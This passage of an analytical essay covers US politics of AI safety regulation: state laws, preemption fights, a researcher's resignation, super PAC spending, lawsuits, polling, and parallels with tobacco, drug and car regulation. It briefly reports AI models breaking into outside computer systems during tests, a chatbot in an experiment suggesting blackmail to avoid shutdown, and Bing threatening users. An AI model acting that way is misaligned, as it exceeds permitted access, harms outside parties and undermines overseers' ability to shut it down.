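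The most ambitious American bill was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Elon Musk supported it. After winning some changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

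A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Companies write their own plans, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its plan.

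New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

Both states therefore mainly require disclosure. Companies must keep the promises they publish, but neither state sets a safety standard of its own or can stop a company from releasing a model.

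### Congress and the states

AI companies have also tried preemption, which the tobacco companies used against city smoking rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

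In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The audits would have gone beyond what either state required, but the states could not have passed stricter rules of their own until the freeze ended.

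By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected slow progress. Late that month, News From The States (2026), in *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

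Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes.

### Coxon's resignation and the attack on safety advocates

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

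On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views.

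Coxon's argument was not new, so novelty doesn't explain why it reached more people than earlier warnings. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion had turned against data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, in February and March 2026, so many readers already distrusted the industry. Several Anthropic safety researchers also publicly backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true or false warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

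The posts did get politicians' attention. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development.

A campaign against safety advocates began almost at once. Johnston (2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and sorted the posts of dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Other posts linked AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine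 lines of attack spiked right after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that much of the criticism came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political organizations, including Andreessen Horowitz.

The analysis is fairly good evidence of who was posting but weaker evidence that they coordinated. People with similar views often react to the same news on the same day, and Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. Model Republic, which published the analysis, is tied to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies.

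The same publication later found more direct signs of paid promotion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) connected tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing company. Most of the articles they shared favored the AI industry or attacked its critics, and most of the posts did not mention payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The links are strong evidence of payment, but in most cases they don't identify the clients. Urban Legend declined to comment.

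Safety groups also pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science program SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to a copy of its announcement on the forum Free Republic.

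### Lawsuits

Some of the pressure on companies now comes through lawsuits. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children. They used consumer-protection law, as New Mexico had against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI separately on November 16 over one of the summer's break-ins, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

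The most sweeping case came on November 12, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). One of the plaintiffs is Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded. The nonprofits argue that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. They are suing under California's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work. To grant their request, a judge would have to go much further than any legislature has. The states' narrower suits seem more likely to change what companies do, as their narrower claims against the tobacco companies did.

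### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and donations. A rival network, Public First, formed months later. While it was being planned, Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's executives and employees would probably provide some of its funding.

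| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; its head, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

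Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The nonprofit could still spend the gift on lobbying and advertisements about policy, and leave its other money for campaigns.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, $21.3 million of it on this race. The figures in the table, mostly from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, add up to about $23 million for the race. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation",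 so Leading the Future gained very little.

Leading the Future's problems grew in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff. A spokesman for Ron Conway, an investor and another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave to safety groups, and Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC, spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

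In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on the South Carolina Senate contest, where two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's record was mixed. It spent against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The $250 million in White's title covers cryptocurrency and AI companies together. Her tracker puts the AI super PACs' share at $79 million, spread over 68 seats.

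These results are a poor test of what voters think about AI. Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data-center measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping some Democrats. But people vote against data centers over issues such as electricity bills and water, which have little to do with whether AI will escape human control. The clearest conclusion is that money couldn't make light regulation popular.

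### Has AI become a party issue?

So far AI hasn't divided the public by party as climate change did. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the AP-NORC polling center, describes a September 2026 survey in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people thought either party would handle AI better, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

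People who agree that AI is moving too fast may have different worries. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. But research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked threats to human survival lowest among its concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. A politician could therefore satisfy much of the public by protecting jobs and limiting data centers, without addressing the risk that most worries safety advocates.

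Trump might have turned Republicans against AI safety, but his signals have been too inconsistent for them to follow. On September 14, six days after Coxon's posts, he called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which then commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on a system for reporting incidents. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

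Other Republicans disagree with Trump openly. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had welcomed data centers but moved to restrict them in the summer, as did Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Trump's supporters have been drawn in by concern about immediate harm, especially to children who confide in chatbots, and about the longer-term threat to humanity. The groups that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America.

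Democrats are also divided. Newsom vetoed a bill his party's legislators had passed, and House Democrats rejected a draft one of their members had helped write. Donors such as Conway gave to Leading the Future, while Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Some early signs suggest that AI safety could still split along party lines. Guardrails Action, a progressive group, warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Nader's labels worked on legislators in both parties, but a threat from progressive groups may carry little weight with Republicans. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to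 the rival camps had already polarized the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. That may be true in Washington, though polls don't show the same polarization among the public.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that authorities connected to an activist. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

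On April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026), he had a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" from AI. Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

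Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Posts on a Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Nolan replies that AI companies have told the public for years that their technology could be catastrophic, and that anger about jobs and the environment was growing anyway. The suspect's reading doesn't establish how much the movement's language contributed to the attack. But people who believe a company may kill everyone have a stronger motive for violence than people who object to its electricity use, so AI safety campaigners have particular reason to keep condemning violence.

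No pollster seems to have asked the same people about AI safety groups before and after the attack, so nobody can measure its effect on support. A large, lasting loss of support seems unlikely. In an NBC News poll a few weeks before the attack, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. In September, a clear majority still thought AI was moving too fast, though the two polls asked different questions. Politicians of both parties also took up Coxon's warning five months after the attack. In the experiments on protest, extreme acts mainly hurt the group that committed them, and no group claimed this attack.

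### What critics say about the movement

Some critics think the advocates exaggerate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support" for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But some serious researchers disagree, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Since no one can check such a figure against past cases, critics can easily accuse him of inventing it, though they would struggle to show that he is wrong.

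Some advocates present the evidence in ways that strengthen critics' arguments. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a real detail deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views, which shows how online audiences can reward the most alarming version of a finding.

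The movement's money draws more attacks than its claims. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the field to the researchers who studied disinformation on social media, and describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" trying to become overseers of the technology. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" whose resignation had the support of a network with a "well-honed media manipulation playbook". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

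Goertzel's evidence is that Coxon held a fellowship at a London institution that had reportedly received effective altruist money, and later won a grant of about $20,000 from a foundation linked to the movement. Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt" and that the exact figure is "online gossip". Goertzel himself builds AGI and has long argued against stopping. Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety groups over the past decade, so the charge that a small elite paid for much of the movement is largely true. But Coxon's earlier grant doesn't show that he was wrong, and the super PACs on the other side depend on even fewer donors.

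People on the left more often suspect the companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the focus on extinction served to "further cement government relationships with the tech industry", because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says in the group's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that "We can’t trust the AI industry to regulate itself" and urges Congress to pass strict rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about advanced AI, sees "a real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies".

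Leading the Future's supporters make a related charge, that safety rules would favor Anthropic over its competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in looking more responsible than its rivals, and it has funded groups that campaign for regulation. But the laws passed so far give it little protection from competition, since California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. A federal licensing system could protect it more, because large companies can afford the cost of approval more easily than small ones.

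## Which lessons from cars, cigarettes and drugs carry over to AI?

The table compares eight American episodes to give a rough idea of which conditions go with rules that last. A remedy counts as ready if someone had built, tested or drafted it before the political fight began.

| Episode | Visible victims | Ready remedy | Who bore the burden | Coalition behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
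| Early state cigarette bans | Few that doctors recognized | No, only prohibition | Smokers and shopkeepers | Broad until the First World War | States repealed every ban by 1927 |
| Drug law of 1938 | 105 dead from one product | Mostly, in a pending bill | Drug makers | FDA officials and women's groups | Still in force |
| Drug law of 1962 | Thousands of babies, mostly abroad | Yes, in draft | Drug makers | One senator and some officials, later all of Congress | Still in force |
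| Car safety law of 1966 | 49,000 deaths a year, widely scattered | Yes | Carmakers | Doctors, researchers and both parties | Still in force |
| Nonsmokers' rights, from 1971 | Anyone in a smoky room | Yes, smoke-free rooms | Smokers | Local groups and health charities | Rules spread and lasted |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973–74 | Same as in 1966 | Yes, but unreliable | Drivers | NHTSA, almost alone | Congress banned it |
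| Saccharin ban, 1977 | Nobody identifiable | No other sweetener | Dieters and diabetics | The FDA and some consumer advocates | Congress blocked it |
| HPV school mandates, 2006–07 | Cancer patients, decades after infection | Yes, the vaccine | Parents and daughters | Merck and a group of women legislators | 2 of 24 states passed one |

The best guide to whether a rule succeeds is whether it mainly burdens companies or users. The laws of 1938, 1962 and 1966 put the burden on companies, and all three survive. Users bore most of the burden in the other five episodes, and four of those rules failed. Smoke-free rules are the exception, probably because smoke affected other people in the room, most of whom didn't smoke. State seat-belt laws also lasted, although they burdened users. A rule on companies can still fail if opponents convince users that they are its target, as opponents of the FDA's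 menthol ban did.

A ready remedy seems necessary but not sufficient. Every rule that lasted had a remedy ready, at least in draft, but so did the interlock and the HPV mandates. Visible victims affect the timing more than the outcome. Congress acted within a year of the elixir deaths but took decades to regulate cars, which were killing tens of thousands of people a year. The breadth of the coalition is the weakest predictor of success. Churches, employers and educators backed the early campaign against cigarettes, and it lost everywhere, while one senator and a few officials had drafted much of the 1962 law before the public took any interest.

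With eight cases and four conditions, any pattern could easily be a coincidence. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may call a coalition narrow because it lost.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

Some of AI's harms already have identifiable victims. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled a lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), an activist log of disputes over AI. But the gravest harms that safety advocates warn about are forecasts, like the cancers that the FDA expected from saccharin, which nobody could have traced to a particular can of diet soda. There is also less evidence for the forecasts about AI than for the FDA's, which drew on tumors found in rats.

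The AI break-ins of 2026 were warning signs, much like the letter that FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey read in 1961 about thalidomide patients with tingling hands and feet. The letter proved little about the danger to babies, but Kelsey could act on it because the drug company Merrell had to satisfy the FDA before selling thalidomide. No American law gives an official similar power to keep an AI model off the market.

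A second difficulty with giving someone that power is that there is no accepted test for whether an advanced AI system will stay under human control. A few animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous, and by 1966 engineers knew which parts of a car injured people. A law that required proof of safety for AI today would either stop all new models or allow them on weak proof.

AI is also popular with people who fear it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In it, 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A rule that took away today's chatbots could be blocked after a public backlash, as the saccharin ban was. A limit on models that don't exist yet would take nothing from current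 users, much as Britain's generational tobacco ban takes nothing from current smokers. That should reduce public anger, though it would do little to reduce opposition from companies that have invested in the next model.

International competition mattered less in the older cases. When the FDA was slow, Americans waited for medicines that the British already had, but a drug sold only in Britain couldn't hurt them. A dangerous AI system could harm people in countries that had banned it, so a country that stops alone loses the benefits but still faces much of the risk. The treaty on CFCs is a closer parallel, since damage to the ozone layer also crosses borders. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and nobody has a safe substitute that does the same work as advanced AI.

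Some AI companies ask for regulation, as companies in other industries have done. Meatpackers did so in 1906, carmakers paid for the campaign for seat-belt laws, and Philip Morris backed FDA control of cigarettes. In each case the companies' support made a law easier to pass and gave them some influence over its contents. Unlike in those cases, several leading AI executives have said publicly that their product could kill everyone, whereas critics of tobacco needed leaked memos to show what the companies knew. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, finds this more worrying than reassuring. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he compares it to a world in which people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

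Advocates may also have much less time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the British campaign against slavery was a hopeful precedent because it changed public opinion so quickly. But it took 20 years to end the slave trade and almost three decades more to end slavery. American smoking rates took about 60 years to fall by three-quarters. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can't plan on such a long campaign, so they have more reason than earlier reformers to look for laws that officials could pass soon.

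### How much evidence should a government wait for?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demands for evidence can delay action on AI as they did on tobacco. They invite readers to guess the origin of three unlabeled quotations, hard to tell apart, that call for better evidence before acting. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. They also found that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article listed only their university posts.

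Asking for more proof was a worse argument about cigarettes in 1965 than it is about AI now, even if the wording is similar. By 1965 researchers had tracked deaths among hundreds of thousands of smokers, so people who called for more proof were ignoring a great deal of it. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a person with no financial interest can point that out in good faith. Casper and colleagues accept that the people asking for evidence are a varied group.

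The stronger argument from Casper and colleagues is that waiting won't produce the evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may come out in court. Casper and colleagues cite the California lawsuit over the Pinto fire as one precedent.

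They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence may justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to hurry with process rules that would produce better evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. California and New York have since adopted some of these ideas, and Illinois added yearly independent audits in July 2026.

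The saccharin episode supports process rules, since Congress ordered more research instead of a ban and later studies cleared the sweetener. The cigarette law of 1965 supports them only in part. The yearly reports it required helped campaigners for decades, but it also barred states from requiring stronger labels, so a process rule can do harm if legislators give up something else to get it.

Process rules can also fail to prevent the first disaster. The 1906 drug law mostly regulated labels, so Massengill could sell the elixir untested. The government could then write a better law because the damage was limited. If the worst forecasts about AI are right, there might be no chance to fix the law afterward. The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose are therefore a good first step, but they would leave companies to judge the main danger for themselves.

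Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create a national framework for driverless cars and limit the states' power over their design. Safety advocates warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Unions, trial lawyers and insurers also objected, and both bills failed. Between 2018 and 2024 more than 278,000 people died on American roads. Frazier and Thierer don't blame the campaigners for all of those deaths, but they write of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster adoption would have saved. Economists have long made the same complaint about the 1962 drug law.

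The principle is sound, but the example is weaker. Some states already allowed testing in 2017, but no company had a driverless service open to the general public. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened one only in 2020. Passing the bills would therefore probably have saved few lives in the years that Frazier and Thierer count. Their claim that driverless cars are now safer has better support. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's log, a Bloomberg discussion found that robotaxis were no safer by deaths per mile. But Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a small fleet's death rate is weak evidence of its safety. Injuries are common enough to compare, and Waymo's cars have caused far fewer of them per mile than human drivers do.

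How far this lesson applies to AI depends on the rule. If officials delay a tool that finds cancers earlier, some patients will die who would have lived, and the comparison with driverless cars is fair. A limit on training more powerful models also deprives people of benefits, but nobody knows what those benefits would have been. A government can also lift a mistaken limit, but nobody could reverse the loss of control over AI that safety advocates fear. The AIDS protests suggest that people waiting for a technology's benefits will eventually confront campaigners who ignore them.

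Frazier and Thierer want Congress to bar the states from regulating how companies develop AI, partly so that America doesn't fall behind China. They name no federal safety standard to replace the state rules. The 1966 car law also stopped states from setting their own design standards, but it ordered a federal agency to write national ones. The 1965 cigarette law required one mild health warning on packs and stopped the states from requiring any others there. If Congress preempts the states on AI, campaigners should care most about whether the new law resembles the car law or the cigarette law.

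### Should advocates build a mass movement?

In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a popular movement would do more harm than good. Movements hold together around fixed demands, but nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, and the right ones keep changing as the technology does. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. AI campaigners can't observe the risk of extinction in the same way, so they would have no agreed reason to change their demands. Leicht expects them to drift toward causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to big technology companies.

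Leicht also worries about credibility, and argues that the Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety donors pay to build a movement, opponents can dismiss even sincere supporters as hired. If some protesters behave badly, the public will blame the experts too, since few people know enough about AI safety to tell the groups apart. Leicht prefers small organizations that speak for a particular group, such as Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

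A few thousand organized motorcyclists did more to change helmet laws than the large majorities who supported those laws. Narrow groups have also won concessions on AI. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026 and got AI safeguards in their contracts, and that the British government retreated on copyright after a campaign by artists. But no occupation or age group has a special interest in preventing human extinction, so such groups are likely to win protections against narrower harms.

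The lack of a visible measure of success is less of an obstacle for AI than Leicht suggests. Drug laws have no such measure either, because nobody can count the people a rejected drug would have killed. They lasted because an agency with legal power enforced them and the public trusted it. This is a reason to want a competent AI regulator more than a large movement, and Leicht may be making the same point in another form.

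Leicht's warning about paid movements is harder to assess. Tobacco companies secretly funded smokers' groups, which collapsed, but GASP accepted help from a lung association and kept its reputation. Concealing outside money seems to do more damage than accepting it. Even people who act alone can be accused of being paid for. Opponents called Jacob Coxon a product of effective altruist money, although he resigned as an individual.

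People who want a broader base think the quiet approach has already failed. Transformer's article on "normies" describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men. In the article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. McCoy thinks job losses, surveillance and data centers are symptoms of a few companies being accountable to nobody, which also concerns safety advocates. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk, worries mostly about extinction but thinks advocates must take "side roads" to reach the public. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in 2025 and dropped him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted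 the wording, but this is the kind of episode Leicht fears.

Coalitions against AI have begun to form. In June 2025 a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence called resistance to AI "disparate and localized". By February 2026 PauseAI had joined a new group, Pull the Plug, for a march in London that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The marchers included illustrators, climate campaigners and people afraid of extinction, who agreed on little more than slowing AI down. Two months later a release on Wired-Gov from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, described a growing anti-AI coalition that also included people concerned about copyright and children's safety.

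Such a coalition may not be able to agree on a demand. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer in 2025 that the climate movement stays coherent because its many factions share one goal, limiting warming. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expected allies with a poor grasp of the facts to overwhelm the safety advocates, and cited data centers' water use as one point of disagreement between them.

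The 1962 drug law is a useful test of Leicht's fear that others will capture a popular cause. Kefauver set out to lower drug prices, but when thalidomide angered the public, his cause lost out to that of officials who had drafted rules on drug testing. Public anger about chatbots or data centers could similarly help pass serious AI safety rules, but only if someone has written them and a legislator wants to attach them to a bill. Otherwise Congress can satisfy the public with a bill on electricity prices.

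Like the Townsend Plan's pension demand, a call to halt AI entirely may win attention and recruits while making smaller proposals easier to attack.

### Which warnings move people to act

Several experiments have tested whether fear of extinction can draw people into such a movement. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index comparing the harms, environmental damage scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction, the lowest, at 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

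*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), a message test with 1,063 people, also found that existential risk mobilized people least. Messages about jobs and children mobilized them most. The other study found that a different harm worked best, so the shared result about existential risk is more useful.

There is evidence that frightening messages work better when they come with practical advice. Someone worried about a data center can go to a planning meeting next week, but someone worried about superintelligence has no obvious place to go. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The London march drew a sixth as many people, though marching takes much more effort than signing a petition.

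The harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act. Transformer reported another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network inferred that weapons were also the most likely cause of protest, which doesn't follow. At the London march, Transformer's reporter asked protesters about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and they hadn't been following it.

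In *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal on the grant-making site Manifund, Social Change Lab itself warned that messages might work in a survey but fail outside it. The group also advises campaigns and wants them to grow, so independent replication would help. The British results may not apply in America. Appeals to national rivalry, for instance, seem to have different effects in different places. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* found that a message about digital independence motivated British adults when it concerned the United States but polarized them when it concerned China, the country that American opponents of AI rules mention most.

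In experiments, talk of extinction did not distract people from the harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about individuals, but it doesn't answer the AI Now Institute's complaint that the focus on extinction brought governments closer to the AI companies. Officials and newspapers have limited time and space, and an experiment on headlines can't measure how they divide it.

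Warnings of extinction can still be useful to advocates. With a staff of three, ControlAI has used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Coxon's warning got American senators talking within two days. Most of the lasting laws in the table came out of hearings and drafting sessions, so a message that fails to draw crowds may still persuade the few people who write bills.

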